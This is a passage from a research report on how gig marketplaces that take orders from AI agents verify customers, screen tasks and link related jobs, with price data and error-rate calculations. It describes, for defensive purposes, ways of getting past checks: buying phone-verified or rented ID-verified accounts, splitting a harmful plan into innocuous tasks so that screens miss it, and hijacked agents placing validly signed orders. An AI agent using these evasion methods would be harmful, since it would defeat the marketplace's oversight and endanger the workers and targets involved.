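Upwork treats customers and workers more alike. According to its help page for clients, it can ask a customer for a government ID, a selfie or video call, a phone number and confirmation of their location. Upwork decides when to ask, and it may put the account on hold if the customer doesn't comply within seven days, so someone who needs an account for only two days could finish before then.

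Most of Fiverr's checks apply to freelancers, who verify a phone number after publishing their first offer (Fiverr, *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer*). Fiverr may ask for ID later, but it does not require verification to open an account and cannot guarantee that verified freelancers are who they claim to be (Fiverr, *Verify your identity*). Its business check, which follows EU law on traders, relies on what freelancers declare about themselves. Those who describe the work as a sideline need only a phone number and a security question (Fiverr, *How to verify your personal and business information*).

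Airtasker's *Posters Community Guidelines* require customers to use their legal name and a recognisable photograph, and limit each customer to one account. But the badge showing that a partner firm has checked a customer's documents is optional. Airtasker's *What can I do to build trust in a Customer* advises workers to ask customers without the badge for a copy of their ID, and to offer their own documents in return. A dishonest customer could use that advice to collect workers' IDs.

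Of the five marketplaces, RentAHuman asks the least of its customers. An agent can open an account and receive an API key by giving a name and an email address, according to Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a copy of the company's instructions for connecting agents. Linking the account to a human operator is optional. Some actions, such as creating extra keys, need a "verified" account, but the instructions don't explain what verification involves. RentAHuman's homepage invites customers to check a worker's verification but mentions no check on customers. The field meant to show workers whether a customer is software has also been unreliable.

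Human Pages asks for even less. An agent needs only a display name, and a contact email is optional, according to Glama's *register_agent*.

### The price of getting past a check

Sellers have offered phone-verified accounts for years. *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas et al., 2014) found that 24 percent of the accounts it studied used numbers from internet phone services. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025) introduced a daily price index for the trade, covering more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

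In the year to July 2025, a phone verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It cost much more in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93) because of the price of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Uber was among the platforms with the most fake accounts for sale.

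Some of these verifications don't work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. Platforms can often recognise virtual phone numbers, while a number from an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. If each attempt costs the American average and the seller gives no refunds, the expected cost of a working account is

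price per attempt ÷ success rate = $0.26 ÷ 0.21 ≈ $1.24

with the worse seller, and about $0.29 with the better one. Even $1.24 is only 5 percent of what a typical RentAHuman job pays. A phone check therefore makes a difference to somebody who needs thousands of accounts, but almost none to somebody who needs one.

Identity-verified accounts cost more, but the evidence is patchy and partly old. In 2019, Comparitech reviewed more than 280 posts about buying and selling Upwork accounts. Sellers asked an average of about $1,330, and the accounts marked as sold averaged around $610. These were freelancer accounts, and buyers were paying for ratings and access to work as well as a verified name. Uber accounts, mostly passengers', cost about $5. Someone who only wants to place an order would need only the cheaper kind of account.

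| Check | What it shows | Known price of getting past it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Somebody can open an inbox | Less than a cent for a Hotmail account (2011) |
| Phone | Somebody can receive a code | $0.08 to $4.93 on average in the five countries above |
| Payment card | A bank will honour the card | No comparable figure |
| Document and face | A real person once passed the check | About $610 for a freelancer's Upwork account (2019) |
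| Business | A registered firm exists | No comparable figure |

Someone can get past a document check by renting an account from a real person who has already passed it. Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* identified 80 Facebook groups where people traded driver accounts for Uber, DoorDash and similar apps. The groups had more than 800,000 members in total, though some people probably belonged to several. Indicator reported in June 2025 that companies were paying people to rent out their ID-verified LinkedIn profiles.

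Uber addresses this problem by asking drivers for a new selfie at unpredictable times, which makes a rented account harder to use. The same test would work less well on a customer whose agent places the orders, because the account's owner could take the selfie and hand control back to the agent, and the marketplace would learn only that the owner was still cooperating.

Accounts are easy to find for sale. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found more than 38,000 listings on open marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground ones. In *SecuritySnack*, security researchers at DomainTools describe a shop that sells Google advertising accounts with agency status for between £5 and €300, explicitly to avoid Google's fraud detection. This is the closest figure in this report to a price for a trusted business account.

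A customer can also hire somebody to pass the check. Mehta and Deshkumar found RentAHuman listings that offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency for registering on a financial platform through a referral link and completing its identity check. The customers apparently wanted the referral bonuses, so the listings don't show the price of getting someone to hand over a verified account. They do suggest that some customers expect to find people who will, for $5 or less, show their ID to a company chosen by a stranger.

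### What payment adds

When a customer pays by card, the marketplace relies on checks that a bank has already made. The payment company may also make its own. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* allow the company to verify people who pay through it. PayPal's *We need to verify your identity* says that the company verifies customers before they can load money into an account, but that people who only want to pay just need a linked card or bank account.

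RentAHuman registers customers with just a name and an email address, but payment can add some evidence of who they are. When an agent on a standard account hires someone directly, the marketplace sends back a link to a Stripe payment page, according to Pkg Stats, so the order also gets a payment record. Enterprise accounts skip this step and pay after confirming that the work is complete.

A payment record does not always lead to the culprit. Russia's Internet Research Agency opened PayPal accounts with stolen American identities. In the Ohio case, investigators could examine the scammers' Uber account but had not identified them by the sentencing.

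Cryptocurrency removes the bank from the transaction. The transfers are often public, but the addresses have no names attached. A marketplace that accepts cryptocurrency without checking its customers has very little information about them to give the police. Thirteen of the 303 RentAHuman listings in February gave their price in cryptocurrency, and Human Pages uses it by default.

Escrow makes the customer commit money, but it does little to deter a customer who always meant to pay, because the money goes to the worker for doing what the customer wanted. It would be more useful against customers who take the work and don't pay. Mehta and Deshkumar propose a lock that would stop a customer from closing a job after people have applied unless the customer pays or formally rejects the applicants.

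A refundable deposit would put the customer's own money at risk, because the marketplace could keep it after proven abuse. None of the five marketplaces appears to ask customers for one or publish a spending limit for new accounts.

RentAHuman has tried charging $10 a month for verification. In *How Two Zoomers Created RentAHuman*, a WIRED interview, cofounder Liteplo said this makes scamming unprofitable. The fee may apply only to workers, whose profiles show verification badges. If customers paid it too, someone with 100 accounts would owe $1,000 a month, but the fee would do little to deter the customer who was prepared to spend $1,800 on an impostor for job interviews.

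### Limits on spending and speed

Suppose a marketplace let new customers spend no more than $100 in their first week. That would buy four jobs at RentAHuman's median price, or 625 at the $0.16 that microtask sites paid for social media work in 2020. A spending limit is therefore a poor control on the cheapest kind of manipulation, which also needs a limit on the number of tasks.

Human Pages limits agents on its basic tier to one listing a week and agents on its higher tier to five a day, according to *Human Pages*, a directory entry for its agent connection. At the higher limit, the RentAHuman account that posted 20 jobs in quick succession would have needed four days to post them. But Human Pages puts new agents on the higher tier for free during its launch. It also limits direct offers to workers to 15 a day but waives that limit for anyone who pays $0.25 per offer in cryptocurrency,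 according to Glama. An agent could therefore send 100 extra offers for $25.

RentAHuman documents nine rate limits for its API, according to API Evangelist, a site that catalogues APIs. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend limiting how fast each agent or key can post, and requiring a person's approval for orders above a set price or number of workers. A customer can easily avoid a per-key limit by getting more keys, and RentAHuman allows verified accounts ten at a time, so the limit has to apply to the person or firm behind the keys.

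The most practical use of identity verification may be to let the marketplace count all of a customer's orders together, even if it reveals nothing about the customer's motives. It would not help with harm that takes a single order, such as the pickup in Ohio.

### Credentials for agents

An API key works like a password, so anyone who copies it can use it. A signed credential is harder to steal in transit because the agent signs each request with a private key that never leaves its computer. The marketplace checks the signature with a matching public key.

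RentAHuman already gives each installation of its agent software a pair of keys and derives the agent's identifier from the public one. According to Pkg Stats, this makes an agent "impossible to impersonate", which is fair as long as nobody steals the private key. But the software also lets a user create new identities and switch between them. Signatures can therefore link orders made with the same key, but orders made with different keys may still come from the same person.

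Other schemes try to connect the key to something outside the marketplace. Human Pages gives agents the option to verify that they control a particular website. BOTCHA, a small verification project, supports an Agent Name Service led by the domain company GoDaddy. This service uses internet domain records to prove who owns an agent. BOTCHA also implements Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, in which agents sign their web requests so that businesses can recognise them.

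Shopify, which runs software for online shops, has gone further in tying an agent to a buyer. Some of its access tokens identify a signed-in customer, and an agent needs separate permission to complete a purchase, according to its developer documentation. Agents using its shop tools must also pass on the buyer's internet address. Gig marketplaces would benefit from copying this address requirement. Investigators traced the Florida pizza orders to a home internet connection, but if an agent had placed them from a data centre, the seller's records might have shown only the data centre's address.

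A marketplace could also require proof that a unique person is behind an agent without learning who that person is. Value The Markets' *AgentKit Unveils New Toolkit for AI Verification in Online Transactions* describes AgentKit, a toolkit that links agents to verified humans in this way. It works alongside x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web service in cryptocurrency as part of an ordinary request. According to the article, payment alone is not enough because one operator can run many paying agents. Proof of uniqueness would support a limit per person and protect honest customers' privacy, but it would be less useful to a court, which needs a name.

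No gig marketplace described here appears to require a credential that ties an agent to a verified person. OpenTask, another marketplace for agents, lets them display public keys on their profiles but accepts unsigned orders. rentme, which has not yet launched, advertises signed requests as a replacement for ID checks. They are a poor replacement because an anonymous customer can also sign requests.

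AI providers could do some of this checking. OpenAI occasionally asks users for a government ID (*Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*), and Anthropic has a similar process for Claude (*Identity verification*). A provider that has checked a customer could vouch for the customer's agent without giving the marketplace a copy of the ID. Providers could not vouch for an agent that runs on an open-weight model on the customer's own computer, so the marketplace would need another way to check that customer.

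### What a verified customer can hide

eBay would have passed any business check when members of its security staff sent cockroaches to a couple in Massachusetts. Felix Kjellberg was one of the best-known people on the internet when he ordered the sign on Fiverr. Both cases involved real, identifiable customers, and a check on their names would have revealed nothing about what they planned to do.

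A signature also reveals little about an order's purpose. A hijacked agent signs its orders with a valid key, and its owner's documents are genuine. The owner can limit the damage by allowing the agent to compare workers but not hire them. If the agent has permission to hire, the marketplace will receive a properly authorised order.

Verification is mainly useful for deterring people who fear being caught and for finding them afterwards. It probably deters a jealous former partner in the same city more than a Russian intelligence officer using someone else's account.

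### What the checks cost everyone else

Honest customers bear most of the inconvenience of ID checks. Upwork deletes its copy of a customer's ID after 30 days, but the outside company that checks it keeps the ID for up to a year and the selfie for up to three. That is a lot of sensitive data to keep for a small purchase such as a logo. If every errand app did the same, a data theft from one verification company could expose customers of many marketplaces.

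Some people will fail the check for innocent reasons. Fiverr's process for freelancers requires a physical ID rather than a digital copy, a computer and a smartphone with a camera. Applying it to customers would exclude people without current documents, some of whom may particularly need help with errands. Airtasker's rule about legal names also creates a difficulty for anyone who goes by another name for their own safety.

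Marketplaces could reduce the burden of these checks by asking customers for more proof of identity only when an order is riskier. They could accept a payment card alone from a customer who wants feedback on a logo, but require ID before letting a customer send strangers to somebody else's home. However, the marketplace must recognise a risky order before it knows who the customer is, and a dishonest customer will describe the order as an ordinary one.

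Small marketplaces have the least money to spend on checking customers. RentHuman, which is separate from RentAHuman, advertises services including pickups and "recon". It had earned $92 in total by November 2026, according to TrustMRR's *RentHuman*. It takes 5 percent of each job, or $1.25 on a $25 task, so it would lose money on a customer's first $25 order if the identity check cost more than $1.25.

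## Screening tasks and linking them together

An identity check shows who posted a job but not whether the job is harmful. To assess that, a marketplace can look for signs of harm in the job's text or compare the job with others. Some marketplaces now check the text of every new job automatically. Comparing jobs takes more data, but a marketplace that doesn't do it has little chance of recognising a plan split into harmless-looking jobs.

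### What the marketplaces ban

The large marketplaces' written rules forbid most of the paid manipulation described earlier. Fiverr's *Community Standards* prohibit fake reviews and artificial followers, likes and traffic. Upwork bans these too, along with private investigations of individuals and jobs that break another website's terms. Airtasker does not allow tasks that involve buying gift cards, withdrawing cash or gathering information about a person or business without their consent. The rule about gathering information would cover the RentAHuman request to track down a named person in San Francisco.

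Marketplaces have different rules for borderline tasks. Airtasker's seem to exclude mystery shopping, in which someone poses as an ordinary customer to assess a shop. Terac is a marketplace where organisations and AI agents hire people, and its *Opportunity Policy* (last updated in October 2026) explicitly allows mystery shopping, site inspections and competitive intelligence. Much of the work an agent would want from a person is of this kind.

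Terac bans 12 categories of task and defines several by purpose, such as tasks "designed to" harass someone. This is sensible, because the same errand can be harmless or harmful depending on its purpose. But customers do not have to state the purpose, and Terac checks only what participants see. It asks about a task's objectives and intended use when a customer appeals a rejection, so a customer whose task passes may never have to explain it.

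A ban also shows little about enforcement. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited fake reviews and tasks that required registering at other websites, but the site's participation agreement disclaimed any responsibility for screening users. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* forbids tasks that break the law or "create an unreasonable risk to others", but doesn't describe how the company looks for them. Airtasker asks members to report violations and mentions no automatic check in its guidelines for customers.

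### From a list of bans to a decision

A marketplace usually combines several methods to apply its bans to thousands of jobs. The cheapest is a set of keyword and numerical rules, like the seven that Mehta and Deshkumar wrote for RentAHuman.

A classifier trained on listings that people have labelled harmful or harmless can weigh many weak signs of harm at once. Topic modelling, a related method that groups words that tend to occur together, does not need labels. In 2011, researchers at UC San Diego applied it to 355,386 job posts from Freelancer.com and concluded that it could largely automate the monitoring of abusive jobs.

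A language model can compare a listing with the written policy. As *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, the platform gives the model an instruction, the policy and the content, and the model estimates the probability of a violation. The platform flags the content if

P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the platform chooses using examples with known answers. A lower threshold catches more harmful tasks but also flags more harmless ones. If the rules change, the platform can edit the policy text, whereas it would have to retrain an ordinary classifier on new labels.

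People then review uncertain or serious cases. Fiverr's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024* describes a similar combination of suspicious keywords, models trained on past human decisions and fixed rules. Human reviewers take over when a model's result does not meet a set threshold.

Marketplaces also differ in when they check tasks. Terac checks a task before it goes live and again whenever the customer edits it, and if the check fails to run, the task does not launch. Toloka's *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks* require every new project on the data-labelling site to pass moderation before work starts. Kelly (2025), in *Building the World's Most Trusted Work Marketplace*, wrote that Upwork aims to remove illegitimate jobs seconds after publication. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a freelance project, but a delivery app that assigns a driver immediately would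 have to check the task before assigning it.

### What the published figures show

The best evidence that language models help screen jobs on a working gig marketplace comes from Upwork (2026). Its language models check every new job post. Out of more than two million posts in 2025, they found nearly 40,000 rule-breaking jobs that Upwork's other models and user reports had missed. Human reviewers handled 62.8 percent of the takedowns that automated models suggested, and the system carried out the rest on its own.

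Upwork requires a model to be at least 90 percent accurate before it can impose minor penalties for job posts, and 95 percent before it can permanently block accounts. Upwork doesn't define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of all posts judged correctly, the requirement is easy to meet, because a model that approved everything would be 98 percent accurate on a site where 2 percent of posts broke the rules. If it means the share of flags that are right, as many as one in 20 permanent blocks could be a mistake.

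EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Fiverr's 2024 report says the company monitors accuracy but gives no figure for it.

Appeal outcomes are a partial substitute. Upwork approved 32,980 of 110,487 appeals in 2025, or 30 percent, the same share the European Commission reports for 165 million appeals across online platforms. Fiverr reversed 17 percent of the blocks and 20 percent of the restrictions that users appealed. Some reversals are due to new information rather than an error, and many people with a good case never appeal. Appeals also can't be used to measure how many harmful jobs were approved, since nobody appeals an approval.

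### A classifier for Fiverr listings

Lee and colleagues reported both kinds of error rate in their 2014 study of Fiverr. They downloaded 89,667 listings in July and August 2013, which they estimated was 84 percent of those active. On Fiverr the worker usually advertises a service and the customer buys it, so these listings were offers from workers rather than orders from customers.

The researchers labelled a random sample of 1,550 listings and found 121 that offered crowdturfing, 114 of them in the online marketing category. They trained classifiers on the words in each listing, its category, its ratings and details of the seller and buyers. They tested more than 30 algorithms by training each on nine-tenths of the sample and checking its predictions on the remaining tenth, ten times over. The best was a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two groups of examples. It wrongly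 flagged 11 harmless listings (0.8 percent) and missed 30 crowdturfing listings (24.8 percent).

The classifier was 97.35 percent accurate, but one that flagged nothing would have been 92.2 percent accurate. The test may also have been easier than screening new listings, which have no ratings or past buyers.

Two of the study's figures are hard to explain. It reports that 6 percent of the sample was crowdturfing, but 121 of 1,550 listings is 7.8 percent. The trained classifier flagged 19,904 of another 87,818 listings, or 22.7 percent. If crowdturfing were as common in those listings as in the sample, and the classifier made errors at the measured rates, it would have flagged about 5,800. Even flagging every listing in the sample's online marketing and advertising categories would have flagged only 19.7 percent of the sample.

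The paper does not reconcile these results, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the classifier made many more mistakes on new listings. Lee and colleagues scanned the titles of all the flagged listings and judged that the classifier had worked well. This supports the first explanation, but only weakly, because they knew which listings the classifier had flagged. If its error rates were the same on the new listings, about 29 percent of the wider set was crowdturfing.

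To test the services, the researchers created five Twitter accounts and bought followers for each from a different seller, paying each seller $5. They received about 46,000 followers within two days, more than the sellers had promised. Two months later, Twitter had suspended 24.6 percent of these followers. The five accounts' scores on Klout, a service that rated online influence from 0 to 100, rose from zero to between 16 and 20. The account with 33,284 followers scored less than four points higher than the one with 756, so buying in bulk did little to raise a score.

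### One million tasks

A false positive rate of 0.8 percent looks small, but its effect depends on how common harmful tasks are. Suppose a marketplace receives a million tasks, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and its classifier has the error rates from the Fiverr study. It would catch

1,000 × 0.752 = 752

harmful tasks and miss 248. It would also flag

999,000 × 0.008 = 7,992

harmless ones. Only 752 of the 8,744 flags, or about 9 percent, would be right. On a site where 7.8 percent of tasks were harmful, the same classifier would be right about 89 percent of the time.

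| Share of tasks that are harmful | Caught | Missed | Harmless tasks flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 58,656 | 19,344 | 7,376 | 89% |
| 1% | 7,520 | 2,480 | 7,920 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 752 | 248 | 7,992 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 75 | 25 | 7,999 | 1% |

If one order in 1,000 were harmful and the marketplace automatically deleted every flagged task, it would turn away nearly 11 honest customers for each harmful order it stopped. Human review of flagged tasks would prevent most of these mistakes. Reviewing 8,744 flags at two minutes each would take a little over 290 hours, which is probably manageable for a marketplace with a million orders.

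The missed tasks are a more serious problem because reviewers never see them. The 24.8 percent rate also comes from sellers who openly advertised followers and links, and a customer with something to hide would be harder to catch.

### How well newer methods do

Recent studies suggest that a model's training matters at least as much as its size. *The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026) compared methods for finding deceptive job adverts that may lead to trafficking. Classifiers trained on labelled adverts reached about 90 percent on both precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful adverts caught), and consistently beat language models given only a few examples. The review *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a similar result for 150,000 Reddit comments. Small language models trained for the task outperformed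 larger ones without that training, and their recall was 25.7 percent higher on average.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that Google's Gemini models caught more of the problem content than OpenAI's GPT-4o, but GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms. In some categories, the Gemini models caught as much as human reviewers or more. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so a marketplace could probably do better today than these results suggest.

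Test sets can also make a screen look better than it would be in use. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used 464 verified job adverts, 35 percent of them deceptive. Few job boards can have so high a share, so at the same error rates, more of the adverts flagged on a real board would be legitimate. Readability and the frequency of risky words were among the strongest signs of deception in the data. Readability would be a poor guide to orders written by an AI agent, which can write clearly whatever the purpose.

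The social network Bluesky gives an idea of how well screening works outside a test set. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that human annotators agreed with 83.7 percent of the service's flags. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the service had flagged only 22.2 percent of those that the annotators considered harmful. The sample probably contained few harmful posts, so this figure is rough. Annotators also agreed with the service less often about replies (71.5 percent) than about posts that started a conversation (90.9 percent), possibly because a reply is hard to judge without the post it answers. A job that is part of a larger plan is hard to judge for the same reason.

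### Why a split plan passes

A screen that reads only one task description can't use facts the description leaves out, and neither can a model asked to write it. If one in 10,000 requests to collect a parcel comes from a scammer and has the same wording as the rest, the screen can either allow them all or block 9,999 honest requests along with the harmful one.

Task splitting is a deliberate way to create this situation. In the JURIST example of surveillance divided into small observations, each observation could look like a site inspection, which Terac allows. A human reviewer who saw only one observation would have no better grounds for rejecting it than the software would.

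Some of the missing information may appear later, in private messages. Upwork's systems also check these for signs of fraud and block attempts to move payment off the site. But even a full record of one job's messages may contain nothing suspicious if the customer has told the worker only about that job.

### What linking could add

Linking means looking for jobs that have something in common and judging them as a group. The main kinds of link require different data to detect, and each can have an innocent explanation.

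| What the jobs share | What it could reveal | Data needed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | One customer's bulk campaign | Order history | A busy firm |
| Payment card, device or internet connection | One customer behind several accounts | Payment and log-in records | A family or an office |
| Recipient or target | Repeated deliveries to one person, or paid reviews of one business | Names, addresses and web links in the orders | A birthday or a product launch |
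| Place | Several people sent to watch or collect from the same spot | Exact addresses | A railway station or a block of flats |
| Time | Workers due to arrive together | Scheduled times | A public event |

Account links are the easiest to use, and they can be very effective. In the Fiverr data, nine of the ten best-selling accounts offered crowdturfing and, by the study's figures, had made about 1.87 million sales, or 43 percent of the total. Fiverr could have examined a large part of the crowdturfing trade by reviewing those nine accounts, without a classifier.

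Some marketplaces already act on patterns in an account's activity. Upwork looks for customers who repeatedly close jobs without hiring anyone, which no single job post would show. It warns them, then blocks them if they continue. Upwork also forbids blocked users from opening new accounts, and Airtasker allows each member only one. To enforce these rules, both companies must have some way to link accounts that appear separate. Many of Fiverr's blocks may also depend on links between accounts. In the EU, it rejected 44,086 listings for prohibited services between mid-February and the end of 2024, but blocked 845,361 users for "account violations". Its report does not break that category down, but lists running several accounts and hiding one's location among the reasons for barring sellers.

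Linking tasks by place, recipient or time is more promising against a plan split across several listings. An agent can write each listing differently and might use several accounts, but if the plan requires five people to visit one house, all five orders must send someone there. In the cases from Parma, Ohio, police followed couriers from victims' homes to the drop-off. If a scammer used one drop-off for several victims, the ride company's records could show drivers carrying packages from unrelated homes to the same place, which would have been a useful warning even though each trip looked ordinary.

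### How much a link is worth

The value of a link depends on how much more common it is among harmful tasks than harmless ones. In the Fiverr study, the classifier flagged crowdturfing 94 times as often as harmless listings (0.752 ÷ 0.008). Suppose that a particular link, such as several new accounts sending people to one address, is 100 times as common among harmful tasks. If one task in 1,000 is harmful, the odds that a task with both signs is harmful are

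(1 ÷ 999) × 94 × 100 ≈ 9.4 to 1

or about 90 percent, compared with 9 percent for the text flag alone. If the task belongs to a split plan and its text looks ordinary, the factor of 94 disappears and the link alone gives about 9 percent. That is too low for an automatic ban but high enough to justify a human review. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the two signs are independent.

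Coincidences set a limit on how sensitive a link can be. Suppose each household in a city receives an average of 0.1 deliveries a week from customers who don't live there, and that these arrive independently. The chance of three or more in a week is

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1² ÷ 2) ≈ 0.00015

so a city with a million households would produce about 155 false alarms a week. Requiring four deliveries would cut that to about four, but a harasser who sent three would escape notice.

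Legitimate deliveries also cluster around single recipients. A bereaved family may receive flowers and meals from a dozen people in a few days, and delaying those orders would cause distress. A rule that links orders from new accounts sharing a device would be much less likely to flag them.

Once a marketplace has found a group of linked jobs, a person or a language model can review them together. The model could apply the same method as before to all the jobs in the group at once. This seems to be untested on gig marketplaces. It would probably work better for detecting surveillance of one house, where the jobs make sense together, than for detecting a robbery that needs only one advertisement.

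Fraud detection is the closest existing model for linking tasks. Upwork reports that new models and rules for scams handled nearly 3.1 million suspected cases in 2025 and stopped about 553,600 suspected scam jobs from being posted. It also makes high-risk customers complete extra verification before they can contact freelancers. Upwork doesn't say how much of this came from links between accounts and how much from analyzing text. Scams are also easier to learn from than other harmful tasks, because workers who lose money usually complain, and their complaints give the company examples. If workers unknowingly help to watch somebody's house and are paid, nobody complains and the company records several successful jobs.

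### When the pieces are on different marketplaces

A customer can also spread a plan over several companies, as eBay's security staff did with their deliveries, so that no single company's records show the pattern.

To link related tasks placed with different companies, the companies would have to share some information about recipients, places or payments. They could avoid exchanging plain addresses by using a formula to turn each one into a code and comparing the codes. But a country has few enough addresses that anyone who knew the formula could calculate the code for every one and work out which address a code stood for. A safer arrangement would use a secret key held by an independent body, which would alert companies only when orders to one address passed a limit.

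Timing would also be difficult. A courier may reach the door within half an hour, so companies would have to share signals almost immediately to stop a delivery. The pizza campaign, by contrast, lasted for more than a year. To detect something that slow, companies would have to keep for many months records of who had received what, and those records would be useful to a stalker.

A single payment company may serve many marketplaces, so it could notice the same card paying for jobs on three sites without the sites sharing any new data. But it would not normally know what the jobs were or where the workers went, so it could tell a marketplace which customers to look at but not whether the jobs formed a harmful plan.

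## Workers, recipients and target sites as checks

Even if companies never share enough data to recognise a plan spread over several marketplaces, a worker still has to do the job, a recipient has to open the door, or a target site (the website a paid manipulation task is aimed at) has to accept the post. Each of them may have information that the marketplace lacked when it approved the order.

### What workers notice

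A driver in Okaloosa County, Florida, agreed to carry a package to Louisiana and became suspicious because the fee was $700. At the pickup, the 87-year-old woman who handed over the package, a taped cereal box, seemed to be following instructions from someone on the phone. The driver called the police, who found $8,000 inside and returned it to the woman, according to Get The Coast's *Okaloosa deputies, rideshare driver save elderly woman from $8,000 scam*. Only the fee would have appeared in the order; the driver saw the other clues at the pickup.

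The retired police officer who stopped the scam in Sedona also had more information than most couriers, because he had picked up the intended victim as a passenger (Giddens, 2026, *Retired police officer stops courier scam attempt on nonagenarian*). James Elmore, the Lyft driver near Miami, even took his delivery instructions from the scammer by phone, but told NBC6 that he didn't think much of it.

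Parcel rules leave drivers with little to inspect. Uber says its parcel service, Uber Connect, required customers to seal each package, confirm that it contained nothing prohibited and keep its value under $100. Drivers are not allowed to look inside, according to RideGuru's *Are Uber drivers being used as drug mules*. A parcel of cash would far exceed the value limit, but a driver could not tell without opening it.

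These stories can't show how often workers refuse, but an experiment on Mechanical Turk gives a rough idea. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) reported on 1,140 workers who each took a five-cent task. That task sent them to a second one, posted under another customer's name, where they had to type out the text in an image. Some then had to bring that text back to the first customer.

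| What the first customer asked for | Workers who came back with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a click on "done" | 73.8% |
| The text on an obviously fake credit card | 62.1% |
| The text on a real-looking credit card | 32.8% |

The gap between the first two rows could be chance, but the drop in the last row is much too large for that. About half of the workers who would have copied the fake card did not copy the realistic one. Still, a third of the workers shown the realistic card copied it. Lasecki and colleagues did not find out why the others stopped. Not everyone who disappeared was refusing, since a quarter of workers failed to return even when the task was harmless.

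Other workers were told to give the second customer an obviously wrong answer. Only 28 percent of those who saw the word typed the wrong one, and the rest typed it correctly. Evidently, some workers don't follow a bad instruction even though they don't refuse it.

### Refusing and reporting

A refusal is only a small setback for the customer. At the rates in the experiment, a customer who wanted 100 results would need about 161 workers for the fake card and 305 for the realistic one. If the customer pays only for finished work, needing more workers makes the job take longer but doesn't raise its price.

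A report can cost the customer the whole campaign. If each of those 305 workers had a 1 percent chance of reporting the job, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁵ ≈ 95 percent.

The 1 percent is a guess, and people who read the same listing won't decide independently. Still, for a job that needs hundreds of people, a few reports that the marketplace acts on would help it more than many silent refusals. For a job with one worker, such as a parcel pickup, a 1 percent chance of a report is nearly worthless. Lasecki and colleagues say that some workers contacted them about the suspicious task, but not how many.

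### Why workers stay quiet

Uber's *I had an issue with my package delivery* tells customers that drivers may cancel a request for any reason, so a driver can in principle refuse a parcel that looks suspicious. Still, Entrepreneur's *Uber Courier Drivers Are Concerned Their Cars Are Being Used* reports that six drivers in the United States and Australia told NBC News they thought they might have carried drugs. One had tried to contact Uber about it, mostly without success.

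One driver took a nearly empty plastic bag to a police station and worried the whole time that the customer was watching. The app showed the customer the car's location, so a customer who knew the area could tell it was outside the station, Business Insider reported. Live tracking reassures customers, but it also makes it more dangerous for drivers to report a dishonest one. An app could reduce that risk by freezing the map as soon as the driver reports a problem.

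Workers can also lose their income. A page from the Parliament of Australia, written when the delivery company Foodora still operated there, says that gig companies could block workers for low ratings, cancelled jobs or speaking out, and that workers had few rights to challenge this. Airtasker's *What happens if I breach the Community Guidelines* says that the company may limit or deactivate an account during an investigation, and that complaints from other members are among the grounds. A customer could make such a complaint about a worker who refused their job. Uber at least lets drivers add their side to a report, with recordings or photographs.

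The City of San Francisco (2023) sensibly advises gig workers not to put themselves in danger to avoid a bad rating, but the city can't restore a worker's rating if following this advice lowers it.

None of this measures how many harmful jobs workers finished because they feared losing their accounts. The effect of pay is just as uncertain. Lasecki and colleagues left open whether more money would have changed their workers' minds. A high fee might tempt someone short of money, but in Okaloosa County it was also what first raised suspicion.

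### Warnings, buttons and paid refusal

Most warnings to workers are about protecting themselves from scams. Military Consumer, a US government site, tells people that paying for online ratings or likes is illegal and that no honest company does it, but the advice is about scams that take the worker's own money. Taskrabbit tells workers to cancel a task if they suspect fraud, such as by a fake customer trying to get their payment details. A worker who is paid on time for posting a fake review has little reason to think of either warning.

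A warning to couriers would be more useful if it appeared at the pickup and listed signs they could check there, such as a sender taking instructions over the phone. Scammers would adapt, but they would find it hard to stay off the phone when the scam depends on keeping the victim frightened.

Each task on Airtasker has a "Report as Inappropriate" link, according to the company's *Taskers Community Guidelines*. This works when the listing itself looks bad. A worker who becomes suspicious after arriving at someone's home needs a report button that works during the job and a person who answers within minutes.

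Paid refusal would go further. The marketplace would pay part of the fee to workers who stop for a good reason, so that careful workers still earn something. Lasecki and colleagues proposed a related idea, rewarding workers who report an attack. As an invented example, suppose that one in 1,000 of a million jobs is harmful, and that workers report 20 percent of the harmful jobs and 0.5 percent of the others. The marketplace would receive 5,195 reports, 200 of them correct. At $5 a report, it would spend about $26,000, or $130 for each harmful job reported, which seems affordable for a marketplace of that size. Some workers would make up suspicions to collect the $5, so the marketplace would have to check the reasons and limit how often one person could claim.

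Lasecki and colleagues also suggested showing a task to reliable workers first and releasing it to everyone else only if those workers raise no concerns. That would suit a new customer's order for 500 likes, but not a ride or delivery that has to start within minutes.

### What to tell workers about the customer

Workers can judge a job better if they know who ordered it, what it is for and whether a person or software placed the order. Each kind of information has a different weakness.

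In 2024, Uber began checking passengers' names and phone numbers against outside databases and showing drivers a badge for verified customers before they accept a trip, according to TechYes, a weak source that seems to have republished another outlet's article. The badge means the name is probably real, but it could also make drivers less careful with a verified account that has been stolen or rented.

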